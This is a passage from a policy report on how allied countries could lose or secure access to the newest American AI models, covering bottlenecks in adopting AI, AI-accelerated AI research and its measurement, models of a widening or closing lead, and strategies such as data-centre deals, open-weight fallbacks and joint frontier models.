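"AI" is the amount of incoming code and "people" is the human effort available to handle it, each relative to its level before AI. The exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity.

| Code coming in | Human effort | Finished software |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times (first two generations of tools) | Unchanged | 1.23 times |
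| 2.8 times (all three generations) | Unchanged | 1.24 times |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | 1.26 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.80 times |

In this example, an ally one generation behind finishes about 1 percent less software. It could gain far more by hiring reviewers or freeing current ones from other work than by getting the newest model.

The study does not cover software that organisations write for internal use, which is much of what an army or a tax office needs. It also has only indirect evidence on quality. In four large app stores, new apps became more common, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase. That could mean the additional apps were poor or that users had not found them yet.

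### Where a new model helps at once

The human bottleneck may ease as models improve. Demirer and colleagues accept that it could if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over more of the later stages. An office that could trust an agent with a whole task, including the checks, would avoid much of the reorganisation that earlier technologies required.

Software security is the best evidence for this. Mosk found that the firms with early access to Mythos were already disclosing more flaws than the comparison group in their first month. They had little to reorganise, because they owned the code and already employed people to repair it. They could also confirm many of the model's findings by running the program. A secret service's hacking unit has similar advantages, so it can probably absorb a new model much faster than the rest of the government.

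Other offices would have to give an agent more freedom than they give a chatbot. In March, Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent, because it sat on top of existing software and couldn't trigger anything in the real world. An agent that can search databases, change files and send orders could save more work but also do more damage, so security staff have good reason to examine it for longer.

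Changing models can also make it harder for users to catch mistakes. Experienced users learn which of a model's answers need a second look. Kahn worries that after a switch they will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Staff at an agency that replaces its model every two months to stay ahead of its allies would have to relearn which answers to check after every switch.

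### Enough computing power to run the model

An agency with the newest model may still lack the chips to use it widely, especially on a classified network, where the agency cannot rent more from a public cloud when demand rises. NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for more computing power, including high-security data centres, but building them depends on funding from Congress.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why this can matter more than the version of the model. Two intelligence agencies want to translate and summarise intercepted messages:

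| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Newest | Previous |
| Messages it can process per day | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share handled correctly | 90 percent | 80 percent |
| Correct results per day | 900 | 4,000 |
| Wrong results per day | 100 | 1,000 |

Agency B gets more than four times as many correct results as Agency A. It would still get more with capacity for just 1,126 messages, since 80 percent of that is slightly more than A's 900. But B also makes ten times as many errors, and someone has to find them. If B is short of analysts, or if only the newest model can interpret the vital message, A may still be better off.

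Computing power can also make up for a weaker model on a single difficult task, as long as success is easy to recognise. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. More attempts therefore help only if the model has some chance of completing the task. The April version of Mythos completed the simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten. At those rates, three attempts with the older version have a 66 percent chance of success, slightly better than one attempt with the newer. Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts, would need nine to reach 61 percent. On a real network, defenders might notice the failed attempts before one succeeded.

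Soldiers in the field may be short of computing power and without a reliable connection to a data centre. OpenAI itself says that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs both. The US Army is developing AI that works when communications fail, but The Cipher Brief describes the project as still at an early stage. Until such systems are ready, an allied unit running a small open-weight model on its own equipment could have more AI available than an American unit that has lost its connection to the newest model.

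## Whether a lead can grow on itself

AI developers can absorb a new model faster than almost any other institution. Their staff have it before release, and much of their work is programming, which models do well. If the model helps them build its successor sooner, that successor should help them build the next one sooner too. A developer that starts slightly ahead could then keep widening its lead, which is the strongest reason to expect the lead to last. In the complete version of this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains its own successor. According to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which draws on the company's internal data, no system could do that by mid-2026.

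### How the loop works and where it stalls

AI research goes roughly like this:

1. Someone decides what to try, such as a different way of training.
2. Someone writes the code.
3. The developer's chips run a small experiment.
4. Someone interprets the result and keeps or drops the idea.
5. The developer combines the ideas that worked in a full-scale training run, which produces the next model.

Models are already very good at the middle of this process. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so full-scale training did not become 52 times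 as fast.

Models are weaker at deciding what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour and asked Claude models for a better next step. Another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time.

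An idea that works in a small experiment may also fail at full scale. In April, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score the results.

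People also slow the loop when they check the work or step in to help. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude wrote most of the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company had to step in at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much the work that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times as fast. Speeding up 80 percent of the work tenfold makes the whole job 3.6 times as fast, and doing that 80 percent instantly would make it only 5 times as fast.

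Experiments need chips and time, even when an AI agent writes them quickly. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Researchers also tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. A faster developer uses up the easy improvements sooner and then needs more and more help from AI to keep its new pace.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

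Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate appears in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for the public to track such work. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that AI collaborated on over 90 percent of the research, but EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports that none of the work counted as fully autonomous.

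The rise is steep, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own models and may be wrong about who led a task. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how fast research moves. If Claude leads the routine quarter of the work while people still do the tasks that delay everything else, the next model may arrive hardly any sooner. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

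Outside evaluators reached a higher figure in November. Staff from METR, a group that tests AI models and their risks, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised its staff.

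The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) questions how far the result applies to messier work, because the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers. METR found other evidence more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

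Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI-aided improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may only have kept progress from slowing. Google also sells AI, so its executives have a reason to advertise what it can do.

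Google still had one of the four highest-ranked models in November. If Anthropic's research really is twice as fast as before, the speedup has not yet left Google far behind.

### Whether the models or the chips deserve the credit

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why this would mean that AI has sped up the researchers' own work far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

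Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. Suppose larger runs normally supply 40 percent of it and better methods 60 percent. To double total progress while training runs keep growing at their usual rate, better methods must supply 160 percent of the original total instead of 60 percent, or about 2.7 times as much. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must do about seven times as much work (2.7² ≈ 7). Cotra estimates four to nine times, or perhaps ten once the easiest improvements have been found.

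Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times. Earlier estimates were much lower. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much, and Anthropic thought the truth was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a low-confidence estimate of about 1.55 times. Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good as before (Kwa, 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. A rise from 1.55 to 10 times within months would be extraordinary, so at least one of these estimates is probably far off.

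Anthropic's researchers may also have had more chips for experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but experiments use computing power too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them, and estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. In one model Tadepalli uses, progress on methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling progress then takes 3.5 times the labour if computing power is unchanged, but 2.5 times if computing power rises by half.

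Others could follow more easily if the speed-up comes mostly from the models than if it comes mostly from the extra chips. In the first case, a developer in an allied country can buy some of the same speed-up with a subscription, while in the second it needs the chips as well.

### When the gap grows, holds or closes

*Agreements Have a Clock* contains a model of a leader that improves through the loop and a follower that also learns from the leader:

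**Leader: dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε**

**Follower: dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − B)**

- F and B are the capabilities of the leader and the follower. dF/dt and dB/dt are the speeds at which they improve, with time t in months.
- K is the leader's computing power, and x is the share of it spent on making models more capable.
- ε is the benefit from extra computing power. At the paper's value of ½, four times as much computing power doubles the speed.
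- φ is the productivity of research, which rises with the capability of the models that help with it. This is the loop.
- a is the speed of the follower's own research at the start, at a capability of 0, and γ is the monthly rate at which its research capacity grows.
- δ is the share of the gap that spreading knowledge, or diffusion, closes each month. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

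A capability of 0 means AI can automate the engineering of AI models, and 1 means it surpasses human scientists in every field. As capability rises from 0 to 1, research becomes ten times as productive. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and another 3 to reach 1.

The gap is easier to follow with constant speeds. If the leader gains ν points a month, the follower gains a from its own research, and the gap starts at G₀, then after t months it is

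**G(t) = G\* + (G₀ − G\*) × e^(−δt), where G\* = (ν − a)/δ**

G\* is the level at which the gap would settle. The report's earlier example with invented numbers had a gap of 30 points, a = 4 and δ = 0.2. Only the leader's speed changes here:

| Leader's gain per month | Gap after 6 months | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 51 points | Grows to 60 points |
| 10 points | 30 points | Holds at 30 points |
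| 7 points | 20 points | Shrinks to 15 points |
| 3 points | 6 points | Closes after 9.7 months |
| 0 points | Already closed | Closes after 4.6 months |

A leader that is three months ahead and stops improving stays ahead for 4.6 months, because diffusion slows as the gap closes. If it instead speeds up once, from 10 points a month to 16, its lead in capability doubles, but its lead measured in months grows only from 3 to 3.75.

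The lead keeps growing only if the leader keeps getting faster. If the leader's monthly gain doubles every year while the follower's own research never speeds up, the gap in capability grows without limit. The follower's lag still levels off at about 4.4 months, because diffusion closes a fifth of the growing gap each month. If the follower's research accelerates at the same rate as the leader's, the lag settles at 2.5 months. A leader that kept its methods secret could stay much further ahead. If diffusion closed only a twentieth of the gap each month and the follower's own research did not speed up, the lag would approach 13 months.

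These results depend on a follower always being able to absorb the same share of the gap. A company without enough chips may read about a new method but be unable to use it, and the lead could then grow much longer. The paper's figures are also illustrative. They assume that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped making progress, both judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Fitting the model to those judgements implies that diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured either number.

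### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model in its own research for months before customers or competitors see it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines this delay with two firms that can race, pause or move at any speed in between. Each sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag. If both have agreed to pause and one secretly resumes, gaining 10 points a month, a three-month lag lets it get 30 points ahead before the other can respond, and a longer lag makes breaking the agreement more tempting.

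In that model, a hidden system earns its developer nothing until release. A real one can start helping with research at once, so its developer gives up less by hiding it than in the model. Hiding it also delays diffusion, because rivals cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot query. If nothing spreads until release and each model stays internal for h months, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ + νh. In the example with a leader gaining 10 points a month, a two-month delay raises the gap from 30 points to 50 and the lag from three months to five, so each month of delay adds a month to the lag. The real effect is probably smaller, since staff who change jobs can take ideas with them before release.

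Anthropic evidently worries that even a description of its methods could help competitors. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Unreleased models also make a lead hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That explanation no longer works once the internal models are included. An ally that watches only public releases may therefore think it is closer to the frontier than it is. Experts at a 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely automated AI research was to accelerate dramatically, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI* lists it among potential sources of "major strategic surprise".

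### Rival developers and allied customers

One developer can increase its lead over rivals without putting customers in allied countries at a disadvantage. If Anthropic sells each new model in Paris on the same day as in New York, faster research at Anthropic gives French and American banks better models at the same time. France's own developers may fall further behind, but its banks fall behind American banks only if they get access later.

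An allied developer such as Mistral is both a rival and a customer of American AI companies. It could use their models to speed up its own research, but Anthropic limits Fable's help with building frontier AI. Heavy use is also expensive. In August, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost more than $600 a day at the company's public prices. At $600 a day, agents for 100 researchers over 250 working days would cost $15 million a year, not including the chips that run their experiments.

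How far allied customers fall behind therefore depends on whether developers keep selling their strongest models. Developers need the revenue, but serving customers takes chips that their researchers could use. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power to improve its models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. If it raised the share for improving models to 80 percent, its research would go about 26 percent faster (√1.6 ≈ 1.26), but its capacity for customers would fall by two-thirds. Few companies would accept that today, but it would become more attractive if a small lead in research could grow into a large one.

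Developers can also hold models back for safety reasons, as Anthropic did when it paused general releases in November. American customers then have to wait too, but the US government would gain an advantage over allies if it could use the unreleased models.

Competition makes it risky for a developer to keep its best model to itself, because customers can go to a company that sells a better one. But a developer whose second-best model beats everything its rivals offer could sell that model, keep the best one for its own research and lose few customers. Allies would still be buying the strongest model on the market, but they would not have access to the stronger one inside a single American company.

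## What excluded allies can do

An ally that loses access to the newest American model can look for a substitute or try to make the next loss less likely. Which is the better use of its money depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, therefore describe four possible futures for middle powers, meaning states with significant economic or military weight but no leading AI developer.

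### Four possible futures

The futures differ in how fast the best models improve and in how far they surpass open or cheap alternatives (the frontier premium). Their names fit the four combinations like this:

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. More computing power brings large gains, developers learn to block distillation, and American models pull further ahead of Chinese ones. The US government then has both the motive and the means to restrict the strongest models. Allied government agencies might negotiate some access, but the public would get very little. An ally's best protection may be to control something the United States needs.

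Tiered Access would be easier on an excluded ally. The best models would still be much more useful than the rest, but slower progress would give the ally time to negotiate its way into a higher tier. Exclusion matters less when open models can do nearly everything the best ones can, as in Adopt for Advantage and Transform or Die. In Adopt for Advantage, an ally could gain by using ordinary models well, at its own pace. In Transform or Die, it would have to reorganise quickly, because its rivals would be doing the same with equally good models.

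A country can be in several of these futures at once. In July, Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in one test of web page coding but was far behind them at writing exploits. A web design firm in Lyon would therefore lose little without access to the American models, while France's cybersecurity agency would lose a lot.

Winter-Levy and colleagues consider supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those worst for middle powers. They warn against waiting for certainty, and point to Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s. Both investments succeeded, but Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 to build computers for AI, ended a decade later with little commercial success.

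### Trading data centres for access

Leicht wants allies to take advantage of American companies' shortage of computing power. An ally would offer a company a site and cheap or guaranteed electricity for a data centre, and the company would promise in the contract to keep supplying its best models. If the company broke the promise, it would lose the electricity for an expensive data centre. If Washington tried to restrict access, American companies with money at stake would lobby against it.

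Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, which Leicht expects the American companies to pay. The host country would contribute mainly through concessions. Industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States, so a European host might have to subsidise the site's power. A site drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so an illustrative subsidy of $50 per megawatt-hour would cost $438 million a year.

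In a June interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that building a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months. A country that started in December 2026 would finish between June and December 2028. It would have to sign the contract well before then, while companies are still short of chips.

Leicht thinks a host country could realistically get a guarantee of parity with the American commercial market, so that any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale there. Parity would protect allies from being denied a model that is on sale to Americans, which did not happen in 2026. As Leicht notes, June's withdrawal of Fable would not have breached such a contract, because American customers lost the model too. The restrictions on Mythos and the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have breached it either, since only selected American organisations had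 access.

An ally's companies would need to meet security standards to join a restricted programme such as Project Glasswing. These standards would probably come from Washington and cover links with China. Leicht thinks cooperation on them would matter more than data centres.

Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, which can bring unrelated disputes into negotiations. The United States and Britain had a technology agreement, but in December 2025 American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI also backed away from its planned British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. As of June, Leicht knew of no country with an access guarantee in such a deal.

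But a company cannot promise to disobey an export order, so Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate too. They call for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops, which they compare to the assurances countries seek for energy supplies.

The economist Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the whole exchange, arguing that Europe would give out permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks and become more dependent on American companies as a result. This is a fair objection to any deal without an enforceable guarantee, because the host would have subsidised a data centre that someone else controls. It is less convincing if the company would lose billions by breaking its promise.

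### Leverage through the supply chain

The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan already make things that American AI companies cannot do without. Chatham House advises other middle powers with industrial strengths to specialise in one part of the supply chain until they are indispensable there. Countries can also do this outside the chip industry. If an American model designs a medicine, someone still has to test it and build the plant that makes it. Leicht thinks Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at occupying such bottlenecks.

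Using this leverage would be slow and costly. If ASML stopped delivering its machines, American data centres would keep running on the chips they have, and Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips with those machines, would be one of the first companies to suffer. A halt in South Korean memory exports would delay new AI processors sooner. But the exporters would lose some of their best customers, and Washington could retaliate, for instance by withholding the American parts that ASML's machines contain.

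Leverage is therefore more useful for discouraging a cut-off than for reversing one. Countries without leverage are unlikely to gain it by building a world-leading industry before the next few generations of models arrive.

### Open-weight models on domestic hardware

A government can prepare a fallback much sooner. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that building domestic data centres to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a specialist field would add a few million dollars per model.

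Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. A cluster of 100,000 such chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so the hardware for one copy would cost about $2 million to $3 million. With $100 million, an ally could buy the hardware for 31 to 52 copies, before paying for electricity and staff. That many copies could keep important services going but would not supply a whole economy.

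Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copy of the weights, because a hosting service can shut off access just as a developer can. They also recommend regularly testing the switch to the fallback and having at least two other suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. A withdrawal like the one in June would then make services worse instead of stopping them.

The fallback also has political risks. In July, companies responded to reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association wrote to two senior officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, asking for safeguards based on a model's capability and use rather than on whether its weights are public. Two days later, a group including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. OpenAI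 and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that decisions in Washington could affect an ally's access to both American models and the Chinese models it would fall back on. It would be hard to stop a French ministry from using a Chinese model such as Kimi if it had the weights on its own machines. But a company that rents Kimi from an American cloud provider could lose access overnight, and both the ministry and the company would probably need American chips to expand.

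### A jointly built frontier model

An ally that built its own frontier model would no longer depend on American developers, but no middle power could easily afford to do this alone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020.

Leicht estimates that a coalition of allies would need about $500 billion over four years. Its members might include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The cost of $125 billion a year is less than half of the $285.9 billion that private investors put into AI in the United States in 2025, and about 0.4 percent of the coalition's combined annual output of over $30 trillion.

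Leicht still doubts that any treasury would pay its share today. The coalition would have no clear market for the model, would have to buy a lot of American infrastructure, and would be vulnerable to American pressure to stop. In the interview, Leicht's support for middle powers building their own frontier models is more conditional than Reed, the interviewer, presents it. Building one is the only certain protection for an ally that believes the frontier will decide everything, but an ally that is less sure can probably manage with a mixture of cheaper strategies.

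The project might also take too long. Allies need it most in Chokepoint World, but progress there is fast, and the most important models might arrive before a coalition that needs four years can finish. The project would have a better chance in Tiered Access.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a shared open model that stays one or two steps behind the frontier. It predicts that most profits from AI will go to hardware makers and to businesses that use models, so the shared model could keep the market competitive without beating the leading models.

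Leicht raises several objections to such a "fast follower". Americans would dislike it, because their companies would have only a few months to sell each model before a free one undercut it, and their defenders would have only those months to prepare. A follower that does all its own research would cost almost as much as a leader, while one that learns from the leader's models would depend on access to them. A model four months behind would also not remove the danger if the danger is a four-month American lead.

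The last objection is right, but a follower could do more than it implies. If an ally refuses to run Chinese models in its power grid, a trusted open model four months behind the newest ones would limit its wait for a replacement. Whether this is worth the price depends on how cheaply a follower can learn from others, and Leicht expects that learning to become harder.

### Faster adoption

Middle powers can already compete in using AI. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued in February that the race they can win is adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Two months later, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and Leicht turned to how allies would get the models at all.

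An author at Forethought, a research group that studies very advanced AI, gives an economic reason why access might be enough. A model earns money only when combined with things such as factories, experts, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several developers compete on price, the owners of those things might keep most of the gains. A German machine maker could then profit more from Claude than Anthropic does. The author calls this the optimistic case, and it fails if one developer has no real competitor.

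Adoption also affects bargaining power. The Forethought author argues that the more allies use American models, the more revenue the companies selling them lose in a cut-off. But heavier use also means that a cut-off disrupts the users more. In June, businesses that had built Fable into their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks, and the prospect of lost revenue for Anthropic did not prevent the directive. An ally that adopts quickly therefore needs systems that can switch to another model.

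### Turning to China

The most drastic option is to make Washington compete with China for allies' support. The Forethought paper argues that middle powers have little bargaining power unless they can credibly turn to China, the only other source of frontier AI. If the United States refused them the access they need for their security, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China. The paper admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

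Many software companies already use Chinese models. ORF Middle East reports that by April, Chinese models accounted for over 45 percent of the text processed each week through OpenRouter, up from under 2 percent in October 2024. But cheap models attract high volumes of routine work, so the figure is a poor guide to what a defence ministry would use.

China could also withdraw its support. According to the same analysis, Beijing has signaled that companies can no longer put a Chinese-developed model beyond the reach of Chinese regulators by restructuring through Singapore. An ally that moved its security work to Chinese models might therefore come to depend on Beijing instead of Washington, and it could lose American intelligence and military support.

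The threat would also be weakest when allies needed it most, because in Chokepoint World the gap between American and Chinese models grows rapidly and Chinese models become a poorer substitute. Washington would still worry that allies could sell chipmaking machines to China, but that power comes from their place in the supply chain.

### Combining the strategies

The table compares the six strategies. The last column is a judgement based on their weaknesses.

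| Strategy | Main cost to the ally | Time needed | Main weakness | Most useful in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres for access | Cheap power and quick permits | 18 to 24 months to build | A US order can override the contract | Tiered Access |
| Supply-chain leverage | Lost sales and retaliation, if used | Decades, unless the industry exists | Few allies have it | Chokepoint World |
| Open-weight fallback | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Months, if chips are available | Future versions may not be published | Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die |
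| Joint frontier model | About $500 billion, shared | 4 years | Members may not pay or agree | Tiered Access |
| Faster adoption | Training and reorganisation | Gradual | A cut-off does more damage | Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die |
| Turning to China | American support | Immediate for published models | Weaker models under Beijing's influence | Mostly as a threat |

No single strategy works in all four futures, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several measures: negotiated guarantees, domestic data centres, open-weight models, computing power shared with neighbours, trained staff and basic cybersecurity. Most are cheap compared with building a frontier model, and several are useful even if no one ever cuts the ally off. Trained engineers who can test and operate an American model can do the same with a Chinese one.

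### The case for "good enough"

Some analysts think governments worry too much about the newest models. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, argues that being first matters in the race between the United States and China, but that other states can get enough capability without building a frontier model, mainly because open models have repeatedly caught up within months. It adds that this approach works only "for now".

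Caffarra disputes that frontier models are at the core of all value and that Europe faces ruin without them. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, is less certain and describes four possible markets. In one, capable models become cheap and plentiful, like medicines after their patents expire, and governments that pay heavily for access now would have wasted money. In another, models become interchangeable but still expensive to produce, like crude oil.

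An ally cut off from AI models could have fewer options than a country under an oil embargo. In 1973 Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands. Both could still buy it elsewhere, but prices roughly quadrupled worldwide. If all the producers of interchangeable models were American, an embargoed ally would have no other supplier.

Cybersecurity provides good arguments for both sides. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding what to fix first often don't require the best model. They think a poor country almost certainly gets more protection today from a pound spent on basic security than from one spent on training models. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, replies that attackers will get nearly the best models through theft, jailbreaks or open weights, so a country with weaker AI than its enemies accepts weaker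 security.

The sceptics' advice to fix basic security first suits most offices in an allied country. A hospital with default passwords, for example, should change them before it pays for Mythos. But a company that writes software for power stations has probably fixed such basics already, and may need the strongest model to find its remaining flaws before an attacker does. Governments therefore still need guaranteed access to the strongest models for a small number of such organisations.

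### What governments have done

Governments had begun most of their large programmes before the June directive, so the sums below mainly reflect earlier plans. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in April. Its £1.1 billion AI hardware plan, published in June, includes £750 million for a national supercomputer in 2030. British firms are building an open-weight national model, due in late 2026.

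Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single American training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain is buying the ability to run and test models, and that its remaining vulnerability is mostly diplomatic. British spending on computers cannot guarantee that the US government will let Anthropic sell in Britain.

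The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and includes four or five data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than the roughly 550,000 already at SpaceX's Colossus 2. The EU also has to import the chips. President Macron has warned that European governments cannot build on models that someone might switch off overnight, but InvestAI would not by itself give them a replacement.

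Japan is developing selected domestic models and computing power as a fallback while staying in global supply chains. Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for over two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed for sovereign AI. The Emirates, with about 11 million people, has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the Emirates and India that most countries cannot realistically achieve complete sovereignty but need not depend on the United States or China.

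Allies have also started to pool what they know. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the same case for AI in general. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will share information about the risks and abilities of frontier models, explore joint evaluations and staff exchanges, and work on technical standards. If Washington again kept a model from the British institute, a Canadian tester who had seen it might be able to help, provided the developer's terms allowed that.

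Cooperation among the Five Eyes countries is more relevant to access because they include the United States. Their home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), the ministers describe "coordinated action and practical cooperation" on national security during the year. The Home Office's version of the communiqué, published on 28 August, has a section on AI and national security, alongside sections on subjects such as state threats, terrorism and organised crime.

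These ministers can arrange for their agencies to warn one another about AI-assisted attacks. An ally that wants a promise of access must also persuade the US Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls.

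## What withholding costs the country that does it

An ally that asks the United States for guaranteed access to the newest models is asking it to give up the power to withhold them, which officials have found useful. Withholding models can protect American technology, but it also reduces American sales, weakens the country's security and damages goodwill.

### The case for withholding

Officials mostly talk about theft and misuse. In the June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A worldwide ban is a blunt response, but it has some logic because a spy can work through a front company in a friendly country. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s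 most advanced* (2026) quotes an official as saying, "It's America making sure the technology is protected."

Withholding also gives defenders time. In September a senior official said the United States should test new models before Britain did, so that it could secure American systems before partners got the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This makes sense for a model that finds flaws in widely used software, because every additional user might exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it.

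Officials talk less openly about bargaining power. Axios describes the restrictions as part of a transactional approach to alliances. In late June, while Washington was restricting their access to models, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. That could be a sign of leverage, but there is no public evidence that the restrictions led them to join, and a European Commission spokesperson said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that such leverage lasts only while American models are much better and allies find the terms of dependence credible. If so, each sudden cut-off weakens that leverage by making the terms less credible.

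### Lost sales

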